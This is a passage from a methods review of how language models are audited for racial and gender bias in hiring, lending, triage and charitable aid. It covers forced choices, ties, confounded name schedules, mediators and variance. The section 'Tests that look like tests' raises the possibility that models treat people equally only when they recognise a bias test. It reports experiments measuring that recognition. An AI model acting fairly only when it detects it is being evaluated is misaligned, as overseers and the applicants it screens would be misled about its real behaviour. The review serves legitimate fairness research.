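*Beyond the Name* (Chen and Xiao, 2026) reports the largest effect of a forced choice. Chen and Xiao wrote 20 base résumés for professional jobs in Sydney and made 31 versions of each. The versions differed only in a closing section on community work, activities and interests. One version had no ethnic markers in that section. The other 30 signalled one of five backgrounds (Anglo, First Nations, Chinese, Indian or Vietnamese) at one of three levels of obviousness, with two separately written texts for each combination. Every résumé listed English as its only language.

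Nine open models compared these résumés in pairs. When the instructions forbade ties, the models selected the other groups' résumés at 0.39 times the rate of the Anglo résumés they were paired with. If each comparison had one winner, the Anglo résumé won about 72% of the time. US regulators treat a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign of discrimination, so 0.39 would look serious. When the instructions allowed ties, seven of the nine models called a tie in at least 94% of comparisons, and the disparity disappeared.

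Chen and Xiao call the ratio spurious. They found that under forced choice the models mostly picked the candidate presented first. The models also favored a résumé with a closing section over the same résumé without one. Résumés with a closing section won 64.8% of these comparisons when the section had no ethnic markers, and 58.8% to 63.4% when it had markers of one of the five backgrounds. Much of the preference detected under forced choice was therefore for more complete documents.

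"Spurious" may still be slightly too strong. If each pair appears in both orders, position alone can't favor one background over another, so something in the text probably influenced the choices, perhaps ethnicity or the particular activities. A forced choice records which option a model prefers but not how strongly, and the ties suggest that the preference was weak.

The models often recognized applicants' backgrounds but did not detectably use them in the scores. Any effect of background shared by the models was smaller than 0.13 points out of 100. Although the résumés listed identical languages, the models named the intended group for 75.7% of them overall and for all of those with the most obvious markers. With the subtlest markers, the rate ranged from 8.6% to 69.0% depending on the model. Tan and colleagues had traced most such guesses to the languages listed, but these results show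 that deleting that line would not be enough to hide an applicant's ethnicity. The shortlisting decisions add little to the evidence from the scores, because most of the models shortlisted everyone.

### A bias that changed direction in charitable aid

By 2026, published tests of language models had found bias both for and against minorities, sometimes in the same model. Lukk (2026) proposed in *FairFund-Bench* that the form of the question caused these conflicting results. The benchmark contains 600 requests for help with medical bills, rent or education, which Lukk wrote by hand and modeled on real crowdfunding appeals. Names in the requests signal race and sex. Fourteen models rated single requests from 1 to 5, ranked groups of requests by priority, and divided $10,000 among the requests in each group.

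When the models rated requests one at a time, they scored claimants with Black names 0.09 points higher than white claimants, those with Hispanic names 0.06 higher and those with Asian names 0.05 higher. When they ranked requests side by side, they placed Asian claimants 0.067 positions below white ones. Hispanic claimants ranked 0.044 positions lower, though that estimate was just short of significance, and there was no detectable difference for Black claimants. All these effects are small, but the direction of the measured bias for Asian claimants depended on whether the models rated or ranked the requests.

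How models divided the money depended on how obvious the comparison was. In what Lukk calls transparent groups, the requests were identical except for the name, and the typical model gave everyone the same amount every time. In disguised groups, each name came with a different story. No single prompt looked like a test, but Lukk rotated names, stories and positions so that they balanced out over the whole set. In the disguised groups that varied race, the typical model split the money equally only 2% of the time, and the average gap between white and other claimants rose from $36 to $121.

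Some of that increase may be noise. The figures average the size of each model's gap and ignore its direction, so chance differences in opposite directions don't cancel. If a model had no bias but its measured gap had a standard error of $100, the expected size of the gap would still be about $80. Chance produces larger gaps when the stories differ than when they are identical, so the comparison probably overstates how much bias the disguise uncovered.

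### The same question in hiring, lending and triage

In *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, Vohra and Ravikiran tested whether the reversal also occurs in decisions that regulators care about. They sent 40,726 requests to three commercial models (Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Terra) and two open ones (Qwen3.5 and Kimi K3). They took 12 job applications, 12 credit files and 12 emergency-room cases from AgentFairBench and presented each under the 40 names Lukk had used. The models rated each document from 1 to 5, made a yes-or-no decision about it, and ranked documents in groups of four, with ties allowed.

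The researchers planned 36 comparisons across three domains and three formats, testing Black, Hispanic and Asian names against white names, and women's names against men's. None remained significant after correction. In hiring, the models shortlisted about 56% of applicants, and the gap between Black and white names was 0.2 percentage points.

Vohra and Ravikiran used four kinds of ranking groups to check what ties mean. In one kind, four copies of the same document differed only in the race that the name suggested. In another, they differed only in a hobby or neighborhood. The models tied every group of both kinds. They never tied the other two kinds, which mixed documents of different quality. One of these used names from four races, and the other, a placebo, used names from a single racial group. So the ties were not specific to race. The models were told that equal applications could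 share a rank, and they ranked equal applications equally. As a result, the most carefully matched comparison produced no estimate.

Candidates listed first in the mixed groups gained an average of 0.11 places out of four, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.03 to 0.18. That is 0.094 standard deviations, compared with 0.049 for the largest effect of race or sex on the rankings. It is unclear from the data which effect is really larger.

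To compare the results with Lukk's, the researchers also ran the original aid requests through their own five models. In the table, a positive number favors the minority group, and the ranges are 95% confidence intervals:

| Compared with white names | Aid requests, Lukk | Same aid requests, Vohra and Ravikiran | Hiring, Vohra and Ravikiran |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black names, rated alone (points) | +0.09 (0.05 to 0.14) | +0.19 (−0.13 to 0.54) | +0.05 (0.00 to 0.09) |
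| Black names, ranked (positions) | No detectable difference | – | +0.01 (−0.04 to 0.06) |
| Asian names, ranked (positions) | −0.07 (−0.12 to −0.02) | −0.06 (−0.17 to 0.04) | No significant difference |

### What remains between the two studies

The studies largely agree on ratings. Both found a small advantage for Black names, about half as large in hiring as in aid. Vohra and Ravikiran don't count theirs as a finding because it wasn't statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons, but they acknowledge that a small, consistent advantage would fit their data. When they let two of the models reason before answering, the advantage in hiring fell from 0.075 points to 0.009.

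The evidence on rankings is less conclusive than "none of 36" suggests. The main test checked whether the effect for Black applicants reverses between rating and ranking, but Lukk had found a ranking penalty for Asian claimants, not Black claimants. After seeing the first results, Vohra and Ravikiran added 600 groups of job applicants, and an equivalence test then ruled out a gap of more than 0.052 positions. That bound is tighter than Lukk's 0.067, but it again applies to Black names. The original hiring sample could reliably detect only ranking gaps of about a quarter of a position or more, so it could have missed a penalty for Asian applicants as small as the one Lukk found. The smallest detectable gaps were 0.13 positions in lending and 0.23 in triage.

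The groups also differed in how easily a name could affect the result. Lukk's stories were meant to be about equally deserving, whereas Vohra and Ravikiran deliberately mixed four levels of quality. If a strong application always beats a weak one, a slight bias against a name will never change their order. The researchers can't rule this out with their planted disparities, because they planted them in the rankings, not in the applications.

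Another difference is that Lukk's ranking instructions did not allow ties. Vohra and Ravikiran suggest that forcing an order may explain part of the reversal. It probably doesn't explain all of it, because in their recalculation of Lukk's data the Asian penalty was larger in the disguised groups (0.075 positions), where the models had real differences to go on, than in the transparent ones (0.050). Some of Lukk's models gave tied ranks despite the instructions. Lukk left those answers out of the main analysis, and including them changed the Asian estimate by only 0.002. But that can't show how the models that followed the instructions would have answered if ties had been allowed.

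In the rerun of the aid requests, both effects were in the same direction as Lukk's, which suggests that the difference came from the materials. However, neither effect was distinguishable from zero. Charity may differ from hiring, the stories may leave more room for bias, or the original effects may have been partly luck.

### A gap that the test's own schedule created

Vohra and Ravikiran also reran part of the hiring test with reworded instructions. Under one rewording, the model rated Black applicants 0.32 standard deviations below white applicants, a gap several times the size of any other effect of race in the study. It would have been a striking result if changing a few words had made a fair model biased.

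The apparent effect of the rewording came from the schedule, which had given Black and white names different applications in this smaller run. Even under the original wording, the applications given to Black names averaged 2.96 points and those given to white names 3.39. When the researchers compared the two groups on the same applications, the effect of the rewording fell to −0.01. They then reassigned the names so that every application got the same number from each group, and the effect was +0.01.

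A tester can easily confound race with résumé content by accident. Suppose a tester has 12 résumés and a list of 40 names whose races repeat in the order white, Black, Hispanic, Asian. A program goes down both lists together, restarting each when it runs out, until it has made 120 combinations. The first résumé gets names 1, 13, 25, 37, 9, 21, 33, 5, 17 and 29, which are all white. Because 12 and 40 are both multiples of four, each résumé is paired only with every fourth name, and so with only one race. Every name appears three times and every résumé ten times, so a quick count would not reveal the problem.

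In the full test, every application appeared under every name, so differences between applications could not be mistaken for the effect of a name. That confound can return whenever a tester runs only some of the combinations.

### Tests that look like tests

One explanation Lukk offers for the equal split of the $10,000 is that the model might treat people equally only when it is obvious that someone is checking. Another is that the prompts resemble bias tests in the model's training data, so the model reproduces the expected answer without inferring why it was asked. The third is that equal treatment is correct when nothing relevant differs. The ties between applicants with different hobbies fit the third explanation well, but they don't exclude the others.

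To measure recognition, Vohra and Ravikiran showed each model one of its earlier requests in a new session and asked what the request was for. They asked once with a list of five possible purposes, including a test for demographic bias, and once without one.

| What the earlier request contained | Called a bias test, with a list | Called a bias test, no list |
|---|---|---|
| Identical documents, names of four races | 100% | 89% |
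| Identical documents, different hobbies or neighborhoods | 100% | 89% |
| Different documents, names of four races | 70% | 2% |
| Different documents, names from one group | 74% | 5% |

The last row contains no comparison between groups, so the 74% is a false alarm caused by the list. Without the list, the models almost never described the mixed groups as bias tests, but they described the hobby comparisons that way as often as the racial ones. They seem to respond to seeing four copies of the same document. Those are also the documents they tie, so this study can't show whether they tie them because they recognize a test.

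Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) found in *EvalDetectBench* that a question can detect recognition well in one model but do no better than chance in another.

Gao and Kreiss (2025), in *Measuring Bias or Measuring the Task*, varied the prompt instead of asking the model about it. They gave six open models phrases about a person's appearance, such as long hair or a moustache, and measured the probability of "he", "she" and "they". Some versions of the prompt mentioned gender or gave an explicit instruction, as bias tests often do, and others did neither. The researchers measured the shift between two versions as

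$$\frac{1}{2}\sum_{g}\bigl|P_1(g) - P_2(g)\bigr|$$

where $P_1(g)$ and $P_2(g)$ are the probabilities of pronoun $g$. If "he" falls from 70% to 30%, "they" rises from 10% to 50% and "she" stays at 20%, the shift is 0.4. For most of the models the average was about 0.5. The changes had a consistent direction: the more a prompt resembled a bias test, the more likely "they" became and the less likely "he". Rewording two published tests in this way changed their results significantly and sometimes reversed them.

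Gao and Kreiss don't think a model has to know it is being tested to produce these results, since it could simply have learned that text about gender tends to use "they". Mentioning gender also changes what the prompt asks, so the experiment doesn't show that the whole shift comes from the prompt looking like a test. Either way, a result from a prompt that openly asks about gender may not carry over to a product that never mentions it. Counting chosen pronouns also exaggerated the shifts compared with measuring their probabilities, much as a forced choice exaggerates a small preference.

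### Putting the question to the payroll model

The tester should start with the question the real screening product puts to the model, in the same wording. If the product scores applicants one at a time, the main test should too. The tester should also use at least one other format, such as a shortlisting decision or a ranking, and report each result separately. If the scores show no gap but a forced choice shows a large one, the preference is probably small, but it could still matter to an employer who uses the model to pick between finalists.

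For side-by-side comparisons, the two résumés should differ slightly in quality. Identical ones will probably tie, and a large difference will settle the choice whatever the names are. Suppose that résumé 42 is the same as résumé 117 except that it adds a payroll certificate. Four prompts then balance everything:

| Prompt | Listed first | Listed second |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Greg, résumé 117 | Jamal, résumé 42 |
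| 2 | Jamal, résumé 117 | Greg, résumé 42 |
| 3 | Greg, résumé 42 | Jamal, résumé 117 |
| 4 | Jamal, résumé 42 | Greg, résumé 117 |

Across the four comparisons, each man has each résumé twice and is listed first twice, so neither the certificate nor the order can favor one of them on average. If a difference of even one certificate always decides the outcome, the tester needs a smaller difference between the résumés, such as a few months' experience.

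The instructions should allow ties, and the analysis should count each tie as a difference of zero. Dropping ties as invalid answers makes the differences look larger. In Lukk's transparent groups, including the ties reduced the differences by 7% for race and 14% for sex. The tester should also write two or three wordings of the question in advance and use each wording with every résumé under both names.

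Finally, the tester should check that the white and Black names appeared on comparable résumés, both in the full data and in every subsample (each wording, each level of quality, and the answers left after removing unusable ones). The model has already scored the 200 résumés without names, so one line of code can average those scores separately for the résumés that appeared under white names and those that appeared under Black names. If the averages differ, the tester should compare the names only on résumés that appeared under both.

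## What is lost when everything else is held fixed

Suppose the payroll tester has taken every precaution described so far and finds that a résumé scores two points lower with a Black name. Some critics would still object to holding the rest of the résumé fixed at all, so more careful editing would not satisfy them.

### Effects that pass through schooling and work

The standard illustration is a 1970s study of graduate admissions at the University of California, Berkeley, recounted by Hu and Kohler-Hausmann in *What's Sex Got to Do With Fair Machine Learning?* (2020). Berkeley accepted 44% of the men who applied and 35% of the women. Within departments, however, women were admitted about as often as men, and sometimes slightly more often. Women had applied more often to departments with few places for each applicant. Department choice is a mediator, meaning that sex affects it and it affects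 admission. Comparing men and women within a department therefore leaves out any effect that sex has on admission through department choice.

A paired résumé test leaves out nearly all such mediators at once. In the payroll example, race can reach the score by at least two routes:

> Race → schooling, years of experience, gaps between jobs → score
>
> Race → name, address → score

Swapping the name tests only part of the second route. If earlier employers turned Black applicants away, those applicants now have less experience to list, and a model that rewards experience will score them lower. A name swap can't detect this effect because both résumés list the same experience.

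Let 0 stand for white and 1 for Black. Let $W_0$ be the record of schooling and work that a person would have had as a white applicant and $W_1$ the record that the same person would have had as a Black applicant. $Y(1,W_0)$ is then the score of the first record under a Black name. The total effect of race splits into two parts:

$$E[Y(1,W_1)] - E[Y(0,W_0)] = \underbrace{E[Y(1,W_0)] - E[Y(0,W_0)]}_{\text{direct}} + \underbrace{E[Y(1,W_1)] - E[Y(1,W_0)]}_{\text{indirect}}$$

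Suppose white applicants' résumés average 70 points, and the same résumés average 68 under Black names. If these applicants had grown up Black, their résumés would have been different and would average 65 under those names. The total effect is −5 points, made up of a direct effect of −2 from the name and an indirect effect of −3 from the differences in the résumés. The paired test measures only the direct effect. A path-specific effect is the part of the total effect that passes through one chosen mediator, such as schooling.

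### Résumés that keep the usual correlations

To estimate path-specific effects, a tester needs résumés in which schooling, experience and names vary with sex and race as they do in the population. Yu, Park and Moon (2026) built 60,884 such résumés in *PopResume*, for nurses, schoolteachers, software developers, accountants and construction laborers. They took each person's sex, race, age, state and education from a US census survey, and estimated years of experience from a long-running study of American households. They drew first names from birth-year records and surnames from the census. A program then turned each profile into a résumé by fixed rules, and models scored it from 0 to 100.

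Yu and colleagues treat education and experience as qualifications, and name and home state as proxies, which carry information about a person's group but have no bearing on the job. This split follows US law, under which an employer can defend a disparity that comes from job-related criteria. Because qualifications and proxies may affect each other, the effect measured through each can depend on which one changes first, so the researchers calculated the effects in both orders and averaged the results.

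The table gives three of their results for sex. Positive numbers favor men.

| Occupation and model | Total | Direct | Through name and state | Through qualifications |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accountants, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | +1.08 | +5.25 | −6.21 | +2.03 |
| Software developers, GPT-4o-mini | −0.03 | −0.88 | −0.78 | +1.63 |
| Schoolteachers, Llama 3.1 8B | +0.98 | +0.09 | +0.05 | +0.83 |

For the teachers, nearly all of the gap came through qualifications. For the software developers, the total gap was practically zero because opposite direct and indirect effects cancelled. Such cancellation occurred in six of the 120 combinations of model, occupation, attribute and résumé format. Both the qualification path and the proxy path were significant in 53 of the 120.

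The "direct" column needs caution. In 80 of the combinations, the résumés neither stated the person's sex or race nor included a photo, yet Yu and colleagues found a significant direct effect in 49 of them. They conclude that the models inferred the attribute and acted on it. But a model can infer sex only from the contents of the résumé, which the program generated from the person's name, state, education, experience and age. Once those are held fixed, sex has no other way to affect the score.

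The direct effect probably comes from the analysis instead. To keep the estimates stable, the researchers sorted first names into male-typical, female-typical and neutral, and reduced seven levels of education to three. Some of the actual name's effect on the model could then be counted as "direct". Very few men have female-typical names, so the method also has little data for separating the effect of being a man from the effect of having a man's name. That could produce large estimates with opposite signs, such as 5.25 and −6.21.

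Adding the direct and proxy columns gives a safer figure, −0.96 for the accountants and −1.66 for the developers. On this reading, GPT-4o-mini favored women's names among developers by about 1.7 points, while men gained about as much from their education and experience. A name swap on identical résumés would probably have detected the preference for women's names but missed the men's gain.

The dataset also describes only people who already work in each occupation, so it omits anyone whom employers kept out. The researchers assumed that first names depend only on sex and age, so a Black woman in the dataset is no more likely than a white woman to be called Lakisha, and only surnames and states can signal race. The researchers have not yet checked whether their method can recover a bias of known size planted in a chosen path.

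The objection about mediators doesn't make the payroll result wrong. An employer did not create the differences between local schools, and it is reasonable to ask whether its software treats equal résumés equally. But the tester can't report the −2 as the whole disadvantage that Black applicants face. Deciding which mediators are fair also requires a judgement that can't be calculated. A gap between jobs, for example, may be relevant to a payroll post, but it may also result from earlier discrimination.

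### Can race come apart from everything else?

Splitting an effect into paths assumes that one link in the diagram can change while the others stay as they were, a condition called modularity. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann argue that sex and race do not meet this condition, and use religion as an analogy. A diagram might show being Catholic as a cause of attending Sunday Mass and of believing that the Pope is infallible. If modularity held, we could send every Catholic to a Saturday service at a temple instead, and "Catholic" would still mean the same thing and have its other effects.

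That is hard to accept, because these beliefs and practices are much of what being Catholic consists of. Individual Catholics can skip Mass, but if all Catholics went to temple instead, being Catholic would mean something different. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann think the same is true of sex. Part of what sex means in our society is that people regard mathematics as a male subject, so there is no "sex on its own" whose effect on admissions we could measure.

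They add that a trait with no such associations would not need special protection. An admissions officer who rejects people with attached earlobes is irrational or unkind, but we don't call it discrimination in the same sense, because earlobes have no bearing on a person's schooling, work or standing in society.

Kohler-Hausmann (2019), in *Eddie Murphy and the Dangers of Counterfactual Causal Thinking*, applied the argument to résumé tests. A tester who wants a Black and a white applicant to be equally educated might give both a high-school diploma. But segregation left many US cities with schools of very unequal quality, so an employer may read the same diploma differently. The tester could name the same mostly white or integrated school on both résumés, or add a test score, but these also mean different things for Black and white applicants. Similarly, a man and a woman who apply for a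 job in identical skirts differ in more than sex.

Kohler-Hausmann still accepts such tests as evidence of discrimination. In her view, they persuade us because most people agree that applicants with these credentials deserve the same response whatever their race, not because the tester has isolated race.

### Varying a part of race, or a signal of it

One reply is that testers can vary the parts of race, though race as a whole is too large to vary. Sen and Wasow (2016), in *Race as a 'Bundle of Sticks'*, treat race as a collection of elements and propose two kinds of study. One exposes people to a racial cue, as a résumé test does. The other compares members of the same group who differ in one element. A payroll tester could run the second kind by giving two Black applicants different addresses.

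Weinberger (2023), in *Signal Manipulation and the Causal Analysis of Racial Discrimination*, replies more narrowly that calling a name one of the "sticks" doesn't explain how testers choose names. Bertrand and Mullainathan needed names that signaled race, so they rejected Maurice and Jerome. Both names are disproportionately African-American, but people in a survey did not perceive them that way.

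On Weinberger's account, a tester can learn about a category by changing its signal. For example, a dealer can find out whether authenticity raises a painting's price by listing an original as a forgery and seeing what buyers offer, without changing the painting itself. The experiment works even though authenticity matters to the price only because of how our society values art. Similarly, a tester can give an applicant the name he would plausibly have had if he were white and see whether the score changes. This doesn't require race to be biological or something anyone could change.

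The dispute also concerns what the signal makes the reader think. Greiner and Rubin (2011), in *Causal Effects of Perceived Immutable Characteristics*, proposed studying perceived race instead of race. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2024), in *What Is Perceived When Race Is Perceived and Why It Matters*, ask what that perception includes. If perceiving someone as Black partly consists of beliefs about his schooling, a tester who holds those beliefs fixed removes part of the effect. But letting them vary introduces a confound if they are separate from the perception.

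This is a problem for the information equivalence that Dafoe and colleagues recommend, under which a cue should change only the belief about the target attribute. Suppose the payroll gap is −2 when the résumés list only "high-school diploma", and shrinks to −0.5 when the tester adds that the school is among the best in the state. Under this condition, the second number is the better measure, because the first also includes the effect of guesses about the school. But someone who thinks that assuming the worst about a Black applicant's school is a typical form of racial discrimination will prefer the first, and more data can't settle the disagreement.

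Hu and Kohler-Hausmann also distinguish between exposing someone to a cue and making that person perceive race. With a language model, the tester controls the exposure exactly. So the argument doesn't undermine the claim that this model scores this text two points lower under these names. Calling that difference discrimination requires a further premise, that equal résumés deserve equal scores whatever the reader might guess about the people behind them. Few would reject that premise when the job is payroll clerk. The tester doesn't have to decide whether race is a cause, a question on which *Causal Agnosticism About Race* recommends withholding judgement.

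Holding everything else fixed is harder when the attribute is tied to another detail on the page. Weinberger discusses a man whose employer fires him for being married to a man. If he had been a woman married to a man, he would have kept the job, which suggests sex discrimination. But if he had been a woman married to a woman, he would still have been fired, which suggests discrimination by sexual orientation. Both accounts fit the same facts, and choosing between them means deciding whether the law's protection of "sex" covers sexual orientation.

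A résumé tester who changes one attribute can accidentally change another. Suppose a cover letter says that Greg moved to the city with his wife. If the tester changes Greg to Emily and leaves "wife", the two letters differ in sexual orientation as well as sex. If the tester also changes "wife" to "husband", orientation stays the same but the spouse's sex changes. The simplest solution is to leave the spouse out. If the letter needs one, the tester can run both Emily versions and report the results separately.

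### Equal averages and unequal spreads

Economists have raised a different, statistical problem. An employer must guess at what a résumé leaves out, such as how careful or punctual the applicant is. Suppose the employer expects Black and white applicants with the same résumé to be equally good on average, but thinks one group varies more. In 1993 James Heckman and Peter Siegelman showed that this alone can make a fair employer look biased against either group. Kohler-Hausmann notes that Heckman has long criticized audit studies for ignoring such differences in variance.

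Let $m$ be the average quality of people with a given résumé, $\sigma$ the spread around it, and $c$ the bar that an applicant has to clear. If quality follows a normal distribution, the share who clear the bar is

$$P = 1 - \Phi\!\left(\frac{c-m}{\sigma}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the share of a standard normal distribution below a given value. When the bar is one unit above the average, 16% of a group with a spread of 1 clear it, compared with 25% of a group with a spread of 1.5. A weak applicant has to be better than the résumé suggests, and a wide spread makes that more likely. When the bar is one unit below the average, the order reverses, with 84% clearing it in the first group and 75% in the second. A strong applicant only has to avoid being much worse than the résumé suggests, and a wide spread makes that less likely.

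So a tester would find a nine-point advantage for the second group using only weak résumés and a nine-point disadvantage using only strong ones, although the employer thinks equally well of both groups. The direction of the gap depends on how good the tester made the résumés. The gap is not entirely spurious, though, because an employer who assumes a wider spread for Black applicants is still treating people differently by race.

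David Neumark published a correction in 2012. It needs résumés of varying quality. A wider spread makes the pass rate rise more slowly as résumés improve, so the two slopes reveal the ratio of the spreads. The last column below adds a real penalty of 0.3 units against the second group:

| Résumé quality | Spread of 1 | Spread of 1.5 | Spread of 1.5 and a penalty of 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One unit below the bar | 16% | 25% | 19% |
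| One unit above the bar | 84% | 75% | 68% |

If the test used only weak résumés, the penalized group would appear to have a three-point advantage. To apply the correction, the tester converts each percentage back to a position on the normal curve. The first group's 16% and 84% become −1 and +1, and the penalized group's 19% and 68% become about −0.87 and +0.47. The first pair is 2 apart and the second is 1.33 apart, so the penalized group's spread is 1.5 times as wide (2/1.33). The midpoint of the second pair is −0.2, and multiplying it by 1.5 gives the penalty of −0.3.

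The correction assumes that a given improvement in the résumé counts equally for both groups. If the payroll model gives Black applicants less credit for a certificate, their pass rate also rises more slowly, and anyone applying the correction would mistake this for a wider spread. Bertrand and Mullainathan's finding that better résumés helped white applicants much more could have either explanation. Varying several qualifications helps to tell the two apart, because a wider spread weakens the effect of all of them in the same proportion, while giving less credit for certificates affects only certificates.

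The payroll tester already has 60 weak, 80 borderline and 60 strong résumés, so the correction needs no new documents. The 0-to-100 scores avoid much of the problem if they reflect the model's best guess about each applicant, since a best guess doesn't depend on the spread. If they reflect the chance that an applicant will succeed, the problem remains. A gap that changes direction between the weak and strong résumés would be a warning sign.

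### Spread in a language model's answers

Wang, Wu and colleagues (2024) apply a related distinction to language models in *JobFair*. They define level bias as a difference between groups in average outcome, and spread bias as a difference in how much the outcomes vary. An applicant who faces spread bias gets the same outcome on average, but a less predictable one.

Researchers took 300 real résumés from healthcare, finance and construction, removed the names and other signs of sex, and made three versions of each. One had the line "Gender: Male", one had "Gender: Female" and one had neither. Ten models scored the versions from 0 to 10, and the researchers ranked the three versions of each résumé by score. Seven models ranked the male version significantly lower in at least one industry, and none showed spread bias.

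This is reassuring about how consistently the models treat each sex, but it doesn't resolve the problem Heckman and Siegelman raised, which concerns how much the reader assumes applicants vary in ways the résumé doesn't show. Wang and colleagues measured how much the models' rankings varied from one résumé to another. A model could assume that men vary more than women and still produce rankings that vary equally for both.

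Another part of the study bears on whether models use sex to guess at missing facts. If they do, the gap should shrink as the résumé supplies more of those facts. The researchers cut the résumés to about 10%, 40% and 60% of their content and checked whether the gap changed with length. It changed significantly in only two models, Llama 3 8B and Claude 3 Sonnet. They conclude that the other models' biases are a matter of "taste" and would be much the same on other résumés. That is a strong conclusion to draw from a null result, especially since the researchers set the significance threshold at $p$ = 0.0005. This allows for 100 tests, but it makes a real change easy to miss.

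### People who hardly exist

Giving both groups the same résumés also produces some unusual applicants. Yu and colleagues argue that adding an attribute to a finished résumé breaks the real-life relationships between that attribute and the résumé's other details. Most construction laborers in the US are men, so a tester who puts women's names on half of a set of construction résumés creates a far larger share of women than any employer would see. A model might score those résumés lower because the combination is unusual.

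If a document with a man's name lists a women's football club, the tester can correct the mistake by deleting that line. But a document that describes a woman working on a building site results from the test's design, not from a mistake. The test gives men and women the same histories, although in the real world their histories tend to differ.

A tester can estimate how much the oddity matters by using two occupations. Let $G_1$ be the women's average score minus the men's in a job where women are common, and $G_2$ the same difference in a job where they are rare. If being unusual costs men and women the same amount, then

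$$\text{effect of sex} = \frac{G_1 + G_2}{2}, \qquad \text{cost of being unusual} = \frac{G_1 - G_2}{2}$$

If women score one point higher than men as nurses and three points lower as construction laborers, then being a woman lowers an applicant's score by one point, and being the less common sex in the job lowers it by two.

Results suggest that both an applicant's sex and how unusual it is in the occupation can matter. The *PNAS* study of résumés found lower scores for whichever sex was in the minority in an occupation. In *JobFair*, five of the ten models were significantly harder on men in healthcare, where women hold 65% of the jobs, than in other industries. But oddity can't fully explain *JobFair*'s results, because most of the models preferred the women's versions about as much in construction, where women hold only 22% of the jobs, as elsewhere.

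It is also debatable whether a model's reaction to an unusual document is an error in the test. A woman who loses points because few women work in construction is losing them because of her sex, which is arguably the kind of bias the tester is looking for. If the model marked down anything unusual, the drop would not be specific to sex. To check, the tester can add an equally rare detail unrelated to sex, such as a hobby of collecting antique thermometers, and see whether the score falls by as much.

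Rare combinations can distort the average even if their rarity doesn't affect the model's scores. Suppose 40% of a company's white applicants have an accounting degree but only 10% of its Black applicants do. The model takes six points off Black applicants with a degree and one point off those without. A tester who puts a degree on half the résumés will report an average gap of −3.5. The gap is −1.5 when weighted to match the résumés Black applicants actually send.

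The second figure better estimates how much the model disadvantages the company's Black applicants on average, and a tester can calculate it from the same scores if the company or a population survey supplies the weights. The tester should still report the six-point penalty separately. It affects few people now but would affect more if more Black applicants earned accounting degrees.

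## Reading published tests that disagree

Three large tests of language models in hiring produced different results. In one, an old model favored white names, while most newer ones slightly favored Black names. In another, Black men got lower scores than white men. In the third, women and minorities got slightly higher ratings than men and white applicants.

### Three tests of hiring decisions

Gao and colleagues modeled their candidate profiles on those of Kline and colleagues and matched four pairs to each of 6,006 real job advertisements. Fourteen models decided whether each applicant should get a phone interview. GPT-3.5, the only model they date to 2023, chose white names 2.12 percentage points more often than Black names (95% confidence interval 1.82 to 2.43). Of the 13 later models, nine significantly favored Black names, by 0.37 to 3.01 points, and four had no significant gap. Two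 of the nine results would not be significant after correction for fourteen tests. GPT-3.5 also favored men, by 1.92 points, while ten of the twelve later models tested for sex bias favored women, by 0.18 to 5.80 points.

An, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Gender and Racial Biases in Large Language Models*, used randomized résumés rather than matched pairs. They made about 361,000 fictitious résumés by drawing work histories, education and skills at random from 25,000 real résumés for 20 entry-level jobs. Each got one randomly chosen name, and GPT-3.5 scored it from 0 to 100. Black women scored 0.38 points higher than white men, white women 0.22 higher and Black men 0.30 lower. The researchers later added four models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and reported in VoxDev's *AI hiring tools exhibit complex gender and racial biases* (2025) that all five models scored women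 higher. They write in one place that most of the models scored Black men lower, and in another that the pattern was consistent across all five.

Gaebler and colleagues altered 801 real applications for teaching jobs and tested eight models on them, then eleven for the published version, *Auditing large language models for race & gender disparities* (2025). They found that the models slightly favored women and non-white candidates. According to the paper's *Supplemental Material*, hiring rates differed by a few percentage points, and the differences were largest when only the top ratings counted.

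| | Gao and colleagues | An and colleagues | Gaebler and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models | 14, dated 2023 to 2026 | 5, from 2024 or earlier | 11, from 2024 or earlier |
| Cue | Names from earlier field experiments | Racially distinctive names | Names from voter records, plus pronouns and titles |
| Base documents | Short synthetic profiles | Résumés recombined from real ones | Real résumés and interview transcripts |
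| Comparison | Identical pairs | Different résumés with random names | Eight versions of each application |
| Question | Yes or no | Score from 0 to 100 | Written summary, then a rating from 1 to 5 |
| Check on noise | None, temperature 0 | 500 random subsamples of the results | Pilot, which found variation of about 0.5 points |

### Putting the effects on one scale

A difference of 0.3 points out of 100 is similar in size to a gap of two percentage points, though it looks much smaller. GPT-3.5 mostly gave scores in multiples of five, so an average drop of 0.3 is equivalent to about one Black man in 16 losing five points. An and colleagues calculated that if employers hired everyone who scored at least 80, about 35% of applicants, Black men would be 1.4 percentage points less likely to get the job than similar white men, white women 1.4 points more likely and Black women 1.7 points more likely.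 The three studies' results therefore differ much more in direction than in size.

The same gap in percentage points can also mean different things when selection rates differ. GPT-3.5's gap of 2.12 points is almost the same as the 2.1 points Kline and colleagues found among human employers, but those employers contacted about a quarter of applicants, while GPT-3.5 approved 91%. GPT-3.5 rejected about 10% of Black names and 8% of white ones, so a Black applicant was about 25% more likely to be rejected. Among the human employers, a Black applicant was about 3% more likely not to be contacted. For positive answers, the relative gap was larger among the employers, who gave them to Black names 8% less often, compared with 2% less often for GPT-3.5. A reader needs both selection rates to see these differences.

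The studies also differ in whether they report the racial gap separately for each sex. In An and colleagues' results, Black men scored 0.30 points below white men, but Black women scored 0.16 above white women. Averaged over both sexes, the racial gap was only −0.07 points, which was not significant at the 5% level. Gao and colleagues and Gaebler and colleagues report race only as an average over both sexes, so their results could also hide a penalty for Black men. Gao and colleagues could check for one, because they have profiles for all four combinations of race and sex.

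### What could explain the different verdicts

All three studies tested GPT-3.5, and they disagree even about that model. It favored men in Gao and colleagues' test and women in the other two. The release date of a model can't explain this unless the researchers used different versions. Gaebler and colleagues name theirs, which dates from January 2024. Gao and colleagues give only the general name and a date of May 2023. (They also date Claude Haiku 4.5 to October 2024, a year too early, though this doesn't affect the main pattern.)

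Every model in Gao and colleagues' study received the same kinds of profiles and the same question, so the contrast between GPT-3.5 and the later models is good evidence that models differ. It is weaker evidence that generations of models differ, because GPT-3.5 was the study's only model from before 2024. Gaebler and colleagues also tested Claude 2, another model from 2023, and found that the models in their study generally favored minorities.

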